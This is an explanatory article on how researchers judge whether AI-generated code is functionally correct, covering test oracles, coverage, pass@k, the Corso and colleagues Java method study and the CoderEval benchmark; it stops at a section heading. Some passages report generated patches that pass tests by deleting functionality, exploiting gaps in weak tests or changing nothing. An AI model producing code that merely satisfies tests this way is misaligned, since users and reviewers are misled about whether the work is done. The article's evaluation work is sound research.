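# How to measure whether AI-generated code is functionally correct against developer-written methods from real repositories

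## What is being measured, and the terms used to measure it

Code is functionally correct if it does what it should for every input it may receive. Speed, readability and style are separate matters. Large language models, AI systems that produce text and code from a written request, now write a good deal of software, and researchers want to measure how often that software works. One common way is to take a developer-written method (a named block of code that other code can call; Python programmers say "function") from a real project, delete its body, ask a model to write the body again, and grade the result.

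### The basic experiment

Suppose an online shop has this method, in Java:

```java
/** Returns the average star rating of a product. */
public double averageRating(Product product) {
    List<Review> reviews = reviewStore.findByProduct(product);
    if (reviews.isEmpty()) {
        return 0.0;
    }
    int total = 0;
    for (Review review : reviews) {
        total += review.getStars();
    }
    return (double) total / reviews.size();
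}
```

The task description consists of a method's comment and its signature (the line with the method's name, its inputs and the type of its result). The researcher keeps these and deletes the body, which becomes the reference implementation. The model gets the description, usually with some of the surrounding code, and writes a new body, which the researcher inserts into the project. In *Generating Java Methods*, Corso, Mariani and colleagues (2024) left the comment and signature in the class, removed the implementation, and took the first suggestion from each of four AI assistants.

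Grading starts with parsing, which checks whether the text is well-formed code. A compiler then translates the code into a form the machine can run. In a language like Java, it also checks that each operation gets a type of data it can handle and that every method the code calls exists. Code that compiles goes on to the project's tests. Code that passes them may still be wrong, so a careful study also uses extra inputs or human readers to check behaviour the tests don't cover.

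Suppose the shop has only one test for averageRating, in which a product has reviews of 3 and 5 stars and the expected answer is 4.0. Four new method bodies could then have the following results, shown with the labels that Corso and colleagues use.

| New body | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Calls product.getReviews(), which does not exist | The compiler rejects it | Invalid |
| Adds up the stars and forgets to divide | The test gets 8.0 | Incorrect |
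| Omits the check for an empty list and divides in whole numbers, so that 4.5 becomes 4.0 | The test gets 4.0 and passes | Plausible, but not correct |
| Divides with fractions and returns 0.0 when there are no reviews | It matches the developer's body on every input | Plausible and correct |

When a mistake surfaces depends on the language. Java's compiler looks up every call before the program runs, and a call with no candidate method is a compile-time error under *Expressions*, a chapter of Oracle's Java language specification. Python looks up names only when execution reaches them. Under Python's *Execution model*, a name that cannot be found raises a NameError; a missing method on an existing object raises an AttributeError. The mistake in the table's first row would therefore count as invalid in Java and as incorrect in Python, and the Python version would pass if no test reached the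 faulty line. This makes the share of invalid code a poor basis for comparing results across the two languages. A static type checker such as mypy narrows the gap by finding errors in Python code without running it, using type hints that programmers add.

### Tests, and where their answers come from

A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, a comparison called an assertion. Software engineers call the source of the expected result a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that separates a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. It need not have an answer for every case. In program repair, according to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), the oracle may be an existing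 assertion, a new test written from the requirement, a reference implementation or a reviewer's judgment. Running more tests samples more behaviour but does not verify the expected results.

Barr and colleagues judge an oracle by comparing it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct code, and complete if it accepts all correct code. An unsound oracle produces false acceptances of wrong code, and an incomplete one produces false rejections of correct code. An oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, have found errors of both kinds.

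Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. A branch is one of the paths that code can take at an "if". Coverage is easy to measure, but high coverage does not mean the code is correct. The shop's one test never enters the branch for a product without reviews, so its coverage of the developer's method is incomplete. The same test covers 100% of the third body in the table, which has no such branch but gives wrong averages. Coverage also does not depend on assertions. A test that calls averageRating without checking the answer covers as much code as one that compares the answer with 4.0. Wu and colleagues warn that a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour it affects.

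### Plausible and correct

The distinction between plausible and correct code comes from automated program repair, the field that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. One such tool, GenProg, makes many variants of a faulty program, favours those that pass more tests, and accepts one that passes them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminated the defect. Of 414 GenProg patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct, and the 5 correct patches repaired two defects.

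The drop from 414 to 110 came from faults in how the patches were graded. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code (a number that a program returns when it finishes), not the image. For the PHP language, GenProg used the patched version of PHP to run the test script, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

The drop from 110 to 5 has a different cause. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Often only one test exercised a buggy feature, and removing the feature's code made that test pass. In libtiff, the patches for one defect removed a faulty overflow check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. After the researchers repaired the scripts and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches,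 all of them plausible but wrong. When they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

The ratio of 5 in 110 should not be applied to language models, because GenProg used the tests to guide its search and so was in effect searching for gaps in them. A model that rewrites a deleted method without seeing the tests doesn't have that guidance. Wu and colleagues therefore want every study to record which tests a system could see while it worked and which the researchers held back for the final evaluation.

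The distinction still applies to newer tools. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced developers' changes in open-source projects with model-written changes and reran the test suites. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best, with 124 passing suites. The researchers then read the code for all 212 changes, tracing inputs through it by hand, and concluded that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. The failures included partial fixes and empty patches, in which the model had changed nothing.

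### The developer's behaviour and the description's demands

Comparing the text of generated code with the developer's is not enough to judge whether it is correct, because correct code can be written in different ways. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct differed in wording from the developer's. Correctness depends on whether the two versions behave alike, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

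No algorithm can decide, for every pair of methods, whether they behave alike. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program P, we can write a method A that just returns 0 and a method B that runs P, discards its output, and then returns 0. A and B behave alike exactly when P stops, so a perfect equivalence checker could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

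This rules out a general method, but a proof may still be possible for particular pairs of programs. A researcher can also test every input when there are few. However, even a method that takes just two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

Researchers therefore test a sample of inputs. Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and looks for different behaviour. One difference proves that the two are not equivalent, but finding none does not prove that they are, because they could still differ on untried inputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) uses automatically generated inputs to test refactorings, which are rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged. Six models produced 4,368 refactorings, and 3,538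 remained after the researchers removed those that failed to compile or ran out of time. Codestral, a 2024 model, did worst, with about 35% of its refactorings behaving differently from the original.

Refactored code must behave the same as the original, but that standard can be too strict for a model that writes a method from a description. For example, the comment above averageRating does not mention products without reviews, for which the developer returned 0.0. Another programmer might return NaN ("not a number") or raise an error, and could argue that 0.0 misleads customers by ranking an unreviewed product below the worst-rated one. Both alternatives would be wrong when compared with the developer's code, even though they are consistent with the comment. Another part of the shop's code may rely on the 0.0, which would make it a real requirement, but a model that was not given that code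 could not know this.

Wu and colleagues treat a difference from the reference as strong evidence of a fault only if the input meets the task's preconditions (what callers must guarantee, for instance that the product exists) and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement. They cite an experiment with 257 repair patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Generated tests that used the reference as the oracle flagged 16 of these patches. Inspection showed that ten had been mislabelled and six were false alarms, caused partly by inputs that broke a precondition and partly by quirks of the reference. The false alarms are a good reason to have someone look at each discrepancy before calling it a bug.

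### Counting successes with pass@k

Language models usually generate code with an element of chance, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Studies report this with pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. The estimator in general use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

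pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of solutions the model generated for a task, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) counts all possible groups of k solutions, and C(n−c, k) counts the groups in which every solution failed, so the fraction is the chance that a random group of k contains only failures. Researchers compute the value for each task and average the results.

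If a model generates n = 10 samples and c = 3 of them pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the plain pass rate. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five samples contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives about 0.83, produces a biased estimate. If each solution passes independently with probability p, then any given group of k fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in their formula is the share of all such groups that fail entirely, so its average value is exactly (1 − p)^k. The biased estimate is too low on average because it applies a curved function to a noisy estimate of p.

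A high pass@k for large k can be misleading. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues studied, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure applies to a user who already has tests to select a passing solution from 100 candidates, not to a programmer who wants a single suggestion in an editor. Also, c counts plausible solutions. Wu and colleagues point out that in program repair, generating more candidates raises the chance of finding a valid fix, but also the chance of finding one that exploits a gap in the tests.

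### From exercises to repositories

Codex was tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises that Chen and colleagues published with the model. Each exercise has a signature, a comment, a reference solution and on average 7.7 tests. Earlier work had mostly scored generated code by its textual overlap with a reference solution, but on HumanEval, wrong solutions often had a higher overlap than right ones. The researchers wrote the exercises by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems.

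A drawback of hand-written exercises is that they resemble interview questions. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Such a function is standalone, meaning it needs only built-in features and standard libraries. The averageRating method could not appear in HumanEval because it depends on the shop's review store. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 70% of functions in popular open-source projects are also non-standalone.

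*EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found much lower scores on code from real repositories. It tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that passed about 80% of HumanEval at the first attempt. On 275 functions from 25 real repositories, the model's best score was 20.73%. That score is now out of date, but the study is still useful for showing how much results depend on the context a model is given. The model scored 20.73% when it was given the surrounding code from the same file, and 7.27% when, with no other change, it was given only the function's signature and description.

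Using real code also brings back the risk of contamination, which hand-written tasks were meant to avoid. A task is contaminated if it or its solution was in the model's training data. Li and colleagues addressed this by using only repositories created between October 2023 and February 2024, after the latest training data they knew of. They had a language model write the task descriptions because writing them by hand would have taken too long, so the tested models did not work from the developers' own wording.

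## One hundred Java methods graded by compiler, tests and two inspectors

Corso and colleagues used only recent code to guard against contamination before Li and colleagues did. In June 2023 they tested four AI assistants on 100 Java methods that developers had added to open-source projects earlier that year. GitHub Copilot and Tabnine suggest code inside a programmer's editor, while ChatGPT and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) were chatbots. Copilot did best, with 32 correct methods, but the scores are out of date because the companies have replaced the models behind all four products. The grading is still instructive because two people read every method that had compiled and passed the tests, and they rejected a third of them.

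### From 75,313 commits to 100 methods

The researchers started with GitHub, the largest public host of source code, and narrowed their selection in stages. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a project.

| Stage | What remained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Projects at least 80% Java, built with Maven, with 500 or more stars and new commits between 1 January and 10 June 2023 | 792 repositories | Other languages and build tools, little-known projects, dormant projects |
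| Check by hand | 769 repositories | Collections of examples and design patterns |
| Commits from that period that add five lines or more | 75,313 commits | Small edits |
| New methods of at least five lines in the product's own code, with a Javadoc comment and a matching test class | 948 methods | Trivial, undocumented and untested methods |
| At least 80% statement coverage, and usable data on dependencies and complexity | 560 methods | Methods that the tests run only in part |
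| Sampling | 100 methods from 52 projects | Most of the many similar, simple methods |

The researchers required Maven because it builds and tests every project in much the same way, which let them automate the work. Stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, served as a rough proxy for quality. Each method needed a comment in Javadoc, Java's standard format, because an assistant would otherwise have had only the signature to go on. The researchers looked for tests by name, so a class called Hello needed a test class called HelloTest or something close to it. This excluded methods that developers tested only from some other class.

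The coverage filter affects the grades most, and it makes the sample unusual. Corso and colleagues kept only methods with at least 80% of statements covered, whereas *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the projects' own tests covered an average of 31.3% of lines in 11 open-source Java projects. Wrong code probably passes the tests more often in ordinary Java projects than it did in this study.

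In the last stage, the researchers sorted the 560 methods by cyclomatic complexity, which is one more than the number of points where the code can branch. The averageRating method from the online shop has one "if" and one loop, so its complexity is 3. The median among the 560 was 2 and the maximum was 25. The researchers took one method from each complexity level before taking a second from any, rather than drawing at random, and they preferred popular projects they had not used yet.

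The researchers also sorted the methods by what they depend on. A self-contained method uses no other code from its project, a class-dependent method calls other methods of its own class, and an externally dependent method calls at least one method in another class. The pool of 560 included 53 self-contained, 101 class-dependent and 406 externally dependent methods. Self-contained methods made up about 9% of the pool, but the researchers planned for them to make up 25% of the sample. Because the sample was deliberately varied, the overall scores are not estimates of how the assistants would have done on Java code in general.

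### Why only methods from 2023

Bard's release date undermines the argument by Corso and colleagues that code from 2023 could not have been in the four services' training data. They reasoned that all four had come out in 2022, but Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, and PaLM 2, which the paper names as Bard's underlying model, appeared in May. Release dates are also a weak guide to training data because a company can put a newer model behind a service without changing the service's name.

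The date of the code is also a problem, because a commit date records when code entered a project, which may be long after somebody first wrote it. The paper's example is a method called removeEmptyValuesFromTolerations. Tolerations are settings in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and they allow a program to run on machines that would otherwise be off limits to it. According to the method's Javadoc, Kubernetes drops settings with an empty value, so a program that saves such a setting reads back something different. The method avoids this by replacing the empty value with null, Java's marker for "no value".

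Red Hat's *When set to blank value for toleration Kafka cluster keeps rolling updates*, a bug report with logs from June 2020, describes what looks like the same fault. A user had left a toleration blank, and the management software kept updating the cluster because every check found a difference between the saved and intended settings. If the method comes from that software, a fix may have existed for years before the 2023 commit, and a model could have trained on the older version. This is only an inference from the matching descriptions, since the bug report contains no code and the paper doesn't name the project behind the example.

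Tabnine's results may also reflect contamination. One of its correct methods was identical to the developer's, and Corso and colleagues suggest that very similar code may have been in its training data. Identical text isn't proof, since two programmers can easily write the same short method.

A researcher can look for contamination by comparing a model's success on code from before and after its training cutoff. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* makes this comparison for GPT-4o on changes to FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The model succeeded on 7 of 45 changes from before its cutoff and 3 of 30 from after it. Contamination would produce a difference in this direction, but the samples are too small to be conclusive, since two more successes in the later group would have reversed the difference.

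### What the assistants could see

For Copilot and Tabnine, the researchers opened the class in a code editor with the plugin installed. For ChatGPT and Bard, they pasted the class into the chat window and asked the chatbot to implement the signature. When the class was too long, they cut methods from the bottom but kept any that the missing body needed.

The chatbots therefore received at most one class. The plugins ran in an editor with the whole project open, but their models received only what the plugins sent with each request, which was not necessarily the whole project.

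### The four grades in use

The table below shows the grades each assistant's suggestions received. Correct methods are also counted as plausible, so each column's total excludes the last row.

| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Bard | Tabnine | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 27 | 29 | 40 | 39 | 135 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 37 | 37 | 41 | 141 |
| Plausible | 47 | 34 | 23 | 20 | 124 |
| Of these, correct | 32 | 23 | 15 | 13 | 83 |

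Of the 400 suggestions, 124 passed the tests, but the inspectors judged 41 of those 124 to be wrong. The share judged wrong was similar across assistants, at 32% for Copilot and ChatGPT and 35% for Bard and Tabnine. The tests ranked the four assistants in the same order as the inspectors did, but counted about 50% more correct suggestions for each one.

These 41 errors are not independent. All four assistants worked on the same methods, so one weak test suite could pass four wrong answers. Copilot's 15 rejected suggestions must come from 15 different methods, but the other 26 could come from the same methods, so there could be anywhere from 15 to 41 weak test suites.

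For 39 of the 100 methods, at least one of the four assistants wrote a correct version, but all four did so for only 7. For 11 methods, only Copilot's version was correct. A programmer using all four assistants would have needed a reliable way to tell which suggestions were correct to reach 39, and the tests did not provide one.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* suggests that this can get much worse without a coverage filter. In the seven projects with test suites, 124 of GPT-4o's changes passed the tests, but the inspectors accepted only 60 of its changes, so they judged at least 64 of the passing changes, more than half, to be wrong. That study graded changes to C programs, most of them bug fixes, and its researchers explain that developers often commit a fix without adding a test for it. The old tests then pass whether or not the bug is gone.

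### Code that depends on other classes

The next table adds up the four assistants' results by type of method.

| | Self-contained | Class-dependent | Externally dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 3 | 29 | 102 |
| Incorrect | 41 | 36 | 64 |
| Plausible | 36 | 47 | 41 |
| Of these, correct | 23 | 38 | 22 |
| All suggestions | 80 | 112 | 207 |

Of the assistants' externally dependent suggestions, 166 failed to compile or failed the tests, and 102 of those (61%) failed to compile. Only 3 of the 80 self-contained suggestions failed to compile. A method that works with other classes has to use their exact names and types, and an assistant that hasn't seen those classes has to guess them.

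Compilation failures account for most of the gap in pass rates. Self-contained suggestions passed the tests 45% of the time and externally dependent ones 20%. Among suggestions that compiled, the rates were 47% and 39%. If the externally dependent suggestions had compiled as often as the self-contained ones, and still passed 39% of the time once compiled, about 38% of them would have passed. In many cases the assistants had got a name wrong, which a reader who saw only the 20% might mistake for a failure to work out what the methods should do.

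The editor plugins should have had an advantage on methods with external dependencies, and Corso and colleagues were surprised at how small it was. Copilot produced 23 invalid suggestions for these methods and Tabnine 25, the same number as ChatGPT, which was given only a single class. Either the plugins sent little from other files or their models made poor use of it. The experiment can't show which, because it never varied the context given to any one model.

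Yang and colleagues did vary it, testing much newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro) on 234 Java functions from real projects. When the models got only a structured prompt with the signature and a description, 43% to 54% of their functions compiled, and 33% to 35% passed all the tests. The researchers then used RepoCoder, a method that searches the project for related code, has the model write a draft, and uses the draft to search again. With RepoCoder, 72% to 80% compiled and 53% to 65% passed. GPT-5.4's pass rate nearly doubled, from 33.3% to 65.4%.

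These tasks differ from those of 2023, so the figures can't be used to measure progress since then. They also count plausible code, because no human inspectors read what passed. They do show that failure to compile remains the main obstacle for Java when a model lacks the project's context. It accounts for about four fifths of GPT-5.4's failures with the bare prompt. Adding context doesn't always help. With HCP, a method that trims the retrieved code before the model sees it, 67.9% of GPT-5.4's Java functions compiled but only 4.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. A gap that large between two capable models suggests that HCP and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked badly together, not that the model has a poor grasp of Java.

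Among the methods that passed the tests, the inspectors rejected 19 of 41 externally dependent ones (46%), 13 of 36 self-contained ones (36%) and 9 of 47 class-dependent ones (19%). The numbers are small, but the tests seem to have been least reliable for externally dependent methods, which were also the type the assistants handled worst.

### Two inspectors and Cohen's kappa

Two of the paper's authors read the 124 plausible methods independently and decided whether each behaved like the developer's. They agreed on 105 and settled the other 19 in a meeting.

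An agreement rate of 105 in 124, or 85%, sounds high, but part of it would arise by chance. Imagine two inspectors who don't read the code at all, and who each mark nine methods in ten as correct at random. They would both choose "correct" 81% of the time and both choose "wrong" 1% of the time, and so agree on 82% of the methods while knowing nothing about them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected from two inspectors who hand out the same proportions of verdicts at random, then

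κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Corso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69, which they describe as substantial.

With p_o at 0.847, a kappa of 0.69 means that p_e was about 0.51. The paper doesn't give the inspectors' separate tallies, but very few tallies fit the published numbers. This one does:

| | Inspector B: correct | Inspector B: wrong |
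|---|---|---|
| Inspector A: correct | 64 | 19 |
| Inspector A: wrong | 0 | 41 |

Here A marks 83 of the 124 methods correct and B marks 64. The chance of both choosing "correct" at random is (83/124) × (64/124), or 0.345, and of both choosing "wrong" is (41/124) × (60/124), or 0.160. These add up to 0.505, so kappa is (0.847 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.69.

The final count of 83 correct methods narrows down how the two inspectors voted. If the meeting overturned no verdict on which they had already agreed, both must have voted "correct" on at least 64 methods, because the 19 disputes could account for at most 19 of the 83. If both had voted "correct" on 67 or more, kappa would be 0.68 or lower. So the number was 64, 65 or 66, and the meeting must have settled at least 17 of the 19 disputes as "correct". In at least 15 of the disputes, the same inspector was the stricter one.

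These disputes affect the study's best-known result, that the inspectors rejected a third of the plausible methods. If every dispute had gone the other way, they would have rejected nearly half. The true figure depends on where one draws the line between a different method and a wrong one, and the two inspectors evidently drew it in different places even though they co-wrote the paper. A longer written rule might have reduced their disagreement.

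Kappa also measures only consistency, so it can be high even when two inspectors share a mistaken standard. The two doctoral students who graded the C changes in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* agreed on every verdict, which shows that they applied the same standard but not that the standard was good.

### A missing null check

The rule that the inspectors used was that a method is correct if it behaves like the developer's, or differs from it only by adding defensive checks, such as a check that an input isn't null. The example with the tolerations shows how this works. In simplified form, the developer's body is:

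```java
if (tolerations == null) {
    return null;
}
for (Toleration t : tolerations) {
    if ("".equals(t.getValue())) {
        t.setValue(null);
    }
}
return tolerations;
```

Copilot's suggestion, simplified in the same way, is:

```java
List<Toleration> fixed = new ArrayList<>();
for (Toleration t : tolerations) {
    if ("".equals(t.getValue())) {
        fixed.add(new TolerationBuilder(t).withValue(null).build());
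    } else {
        fixed.add(t);
    }
}
return fixed;
```

If the caller passes null instead of a list, the developer's method returns null, but Copilot's crashes with a NullPointerException. Copilot's version passed all the tests, so none of them can have covered this case. The inspectors marked it plausible but not correct because it lacked the null check.

The Javadoc describes the input as a list of tolerations, explains what to do with a toleration whose value is an empty string, and describes the output as a list with the empty strings fixed. It doesn't mention a missing list, so a programmer who had only this comment could reasonably assume there would always be a list. Java developers seldom write down what callers must guarantee, so gaps like this are common.

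An assistant loses credit for leaving out a check that the developer wrote, even if nobody asked for it, but keeps full credit after adding one. This is reasonable because an added check usually changes what happens only on inputs where the developer's code would have crashed, so callers that worked before still work. Leaving out a check makes a call crash that used to succeed. The inspectors' rule is close to what computer scientists call refinement, in which a replacement does everything the original did and perhaps handles more cases. The developer's branch for null also suggests that some caller needs it, and putting Copilot's version into the project could break that caller.

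The rule is sensible for a team deciding whether to merge the code. It works less well as a measure of how good the assistant is, because the verdict depends on how careful the developer was. If Copilot's body had been in the project and the developer's had been the candidate, the null check would have been a harmless extra and no reason to reject the candidate. By Wu and colleagues' standard, Copilot's departure from the reference is not strong evidence of a fault, because the Javadoc doesn't call for the check.

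Sometimes the developer's code contradicts the requirement. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, one task was to write a function for jansson, a JSON library, that counts the elements in an object. According to the developer's description, the function should return 0 if the input is not an object, but the developer's code returned −1. The code from GPT-4o and the other two models was written to return 0, though it failed to compile for other reasons. If it had compiled, an inspector who checked only whether it behaved like the developer's code would have marked it wrong for following the description.

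Defensive checks can also cause harm. A method that returns an empty result when given null can hide a mistake elsewhere that a crash would have revealed.

Copilot's version also differs from the developer's in a way the paper doesn't discuss. The developer's method edits the tolerations it receives, while Copilot's leaves them unchanged and builds a new list with corrected copies. The returned list has the right values either way, but a caller that keeps using the original list gets corrected values only from the developer's method. Judged strictly by behaviour, Copilot's suggestion would still have been wrong with a null check added. It is unclear whether the inspectors would have agreed, and their written rule covers only the extra checks.

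*Assessing AI-Based Code Assistants in Method Generation Tasks* (Corso, Mariani and colleagues, 2024), a short summary of the same study, defines correct code as code equivalent to the developers', without the exception for defensive checks. It reports average rates of 31% plausible and 21% correct and concludes that tests cannot accurately establish correctness. The conclusion is sound, but the ten-point gap includes methods rejected for different reasons. Some of the 41 rejected methods presumably did something that their Javadoc ruled out. Others, like Copilot's, differed from the developers' code on a point that the Javadoc left open. The researchers don't break the 41 down by reason, so readers can't tell how many would still be wrong if judged against the Javadoc instead of the developers' code.

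### Errors that the grading could not catch

A few of the paper's labels and counts are inconsistent. For example, Bard's version of the tolerations method calls value(), which the Toleration class doesn't have. Corso and colleagues label this suggestion incorrect, but under their scheme it should be invalid because Java's compiler rejects such a call.

This could be a slip in one example, or the researchers may have reserved "invalid" for faulty syntax, such as a misplaced bracket, and counted unknown names as incorrect. A slip is more likely, because 102 externally dependent suggestions were invalid and only 3 self-contained ones were. Unknown names and mismatched types would explain that difference, whereas misplaced brackets should be no more common when a method uses other classes. If the researchers did count some unknown names or mismatched types as incorrect, the true number of compile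 failures is higher than 102.

The sizes of the three classes don't match either. The text on sampling gives 25 self-contained, 30 class-dependent and 45 externally dependent methods, while the results add up to 20, 28 and 52. Perhaps the researchers moved seven methods to a more dependent class, but the paper doesn't mention it. Copilot's success rate on externally dependent methods is 15% with 52 in the class and would be 18% with 45, so the finding holds with either count. One of Bard's externally dependent results is missing from the breakdown, so the column above adds up to 207 instead of 208.

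A more serious limit is that the inspectors read only the code that had passed, so the study corrected for false acceptances but not false rejections. Some of the 141 suggestions that compiled but failed a test may have been reasonable. For example, a test can require the exact wording of an error message, which could not be inferred from the Javadoc.

Some of the 135 invalid suggestions may also have been nearly correct. Java code has to import most of the classes it uses at the top of the file, and an assistant that writes only a method's body may have no chance to add an import. A programmer can fix that with a keystroke. Corso and colleagues don't describe a step for adding missing imports, so good code that lacked one may have counted as invalid.

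Reading a sample of the failures would have given an estimate of the false rejections. The inspectors in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* did read the failures, and in one project their verdicts conflict with the automatic checks. They judged 10 of GPT-4o's 24 changes to Bison, a tool for building parsers, to be correct. Only 5 of the changes had passed the tests and another 4 had no test results, so at least one change the inspectors accepted must have failed a test or failed to compile. The test may have been too strict, but if the change didn't compile, the inspectors were wrong.

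## CoderEval: adding tests to real functions, and an audit of those tests

Corso and colleagues used only methods that a project's own tests already ran almost in full. Yu and colleagues built CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Python functions and 230 Java methods from open-source projects, and wrote more tests where the existing ones missed part of a function. CoderEval grades code only by its tests, so the results depend on how good those tests are. In 2025, other researchers ran simple checks on the tests and discarded nearly a fifth of the tasks.

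### Choosing the functions and writing the tests

Developers tag their GitHub projects with labels such as "json" or "logging". Yu and colleagues took the 14 most frequent tags and the five projects with the most stars under each. From these they extracted the functions that had a comment in English, ran in their test environment and passed the project's own tests. With the help of 13 experienced engineers, they then selected by hand the functions that had more than three lines, had a docstring (the comment that describes a function, like Javadoc in Java) that reflected what the code did, and were of a kind that at least one engineer thought developers often used. To keep the number of projects down, they favoured those with many suitable functions, and ended up with 43 Python projects and 10 Java projects.

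Two of the 14 tags are "datastructures" and "leetcode", which is named after a website of programming exercises. Projects with these tags tend to be collections of worked exercises, which Corso and colleagues removed by hand. The engineers may have filtered out most of them, but the tags are an odd starting point for a benchmark of practical code.

For each function, the researchers measured what percentage of its branches the project's tests executed. If this was below 100%, the paper's first author added tests to bring it to 100% where possible. Running a project's whole test suite for every attempt would have taken too long, so the researchers mapped which functions call which and kept only the tests that could reach the function. They converted these tests into small standalone programs.

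The projects run inside Docker, which packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs so that it should behave the same on any computer. The platform replaces the developer's code with the model's and runs the tests. For Java, it first recompiles the changed files, and code that doesn't compile fails. A CoderEval score therefore combines invalid and incorrect code, which Corso and colleagues counted separately.

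### Six levels of dependency

Yu and colleagues sort the functions by their most distant dependency. For example, a function that uses a standard library and calls another method of its own class belongs to the class level. The first two levels in the table are standalone and the other four are non-standalone. The scores are for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) with one attempt per task, and the numbers of tasks are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

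| Level | What the function needs | Python tasks | Python score | Java tasks | Java score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Only what is built into the language | 35 | 52.3% | 55 | 61.8% |
| Standard library | Modules that come with the language | 28 | 15.4% | 25 | 71.6% |
| Public library | Packages that have to be installed | 21 | 21.4% | 6, together with the file level | 0% |
| Class | Other code in the same class | 55 | 8.7% | 100 | 22.4% |
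| File | Other code in the same file | 68 | 21.0% | See public library | 0% |
| Project | Code in the project's other files | 23 | 9.6% | 44 | 16.1% |

ChatGPT scored 35.9% on standalone Python functions and 15.5% on other Python functions. The gap was wider in Java, where it scored 64.9% and 19.7%. CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, two much smaller models, also did far better on standalone functions. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

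Missing names probably account for much of the gap, as with the assistants that Corso and colleagues tested, because the models saw only a signature and a docstring, not the project's code. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 similarly bare prompts. The models passed 23% to 27% of the Python tasks, compared with 21% for ChatGPT. Better models would presumably have gained more if ability had been the main obstacle.

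ChatGPT did worse on Python functions that use only the standard library than on functions that need other code from their file, so how far away a function's dependencies are doesn't fully explain the scores either. The zeros for Java mean little because they are based on only six tasks.

Whether CoderEval is harder than HumanEval also depends on the model. Given ten attempts, ChatGPT solved 73% of HumanEval's Python exercises and 30% of CoderEval's Python tasks, but CodeGen and PanGu-Coder did slightly better on CoderEval. Yu and colleagues explain that HumanEval's exercises are more algorithmic, while CoderEval's standalone functions do simple, practical jobs such as converting a number to text. For a weak model, the easier logic could make up for the missing context.

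### What the 70% figure covers

Yu and colleagues ran a program analysis on the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each language and found that more than 70% of the functions were non-standalone. That figure includes functions that depend only on an installed package, so the share that depends on project code is lower.

The share of functions that use other code from their project can also be higher in a different sample. It was 91% in the pool from which Corso and colleagues drew their Java methods, perhaps partly because the pool left out very short methods, which are less likely to call other code. The exact percentage depends on such choices, but in both samples most functions couldn't be written without knowing something about the code around them.

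CoderEval has a similar mix, with 73% of its Python tasks and 65% of its Java tasks non-standalone. However, one selection rule removed the functions that depend most heavily on other code. A function had to contain fewer than ten contextual tokens, which are names of types, variables and functions defined elsewhere. The averageRating method from the online shop has five (Product, Review, reviewStore, findByProduct and getStars), or eight if we count List, isEmpty and size from Java's standard library. It would qualify either way, but a version that also wrote to a log and saved the result might not.

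Yu and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that functions too difficult for every language model don't belong in a benchmark. This is partly right, since a task that every model fails can't help rank them. But the rule reflects what models could do at the time without access to the project. A coding tool that can search the project can look up ten names almost as easily as five. The rule also makes CoderEval a poor guide to how often a model would succeed on non-standalone functions in general, because it excludes those with the most names to get right.

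### Two descriptions of each function

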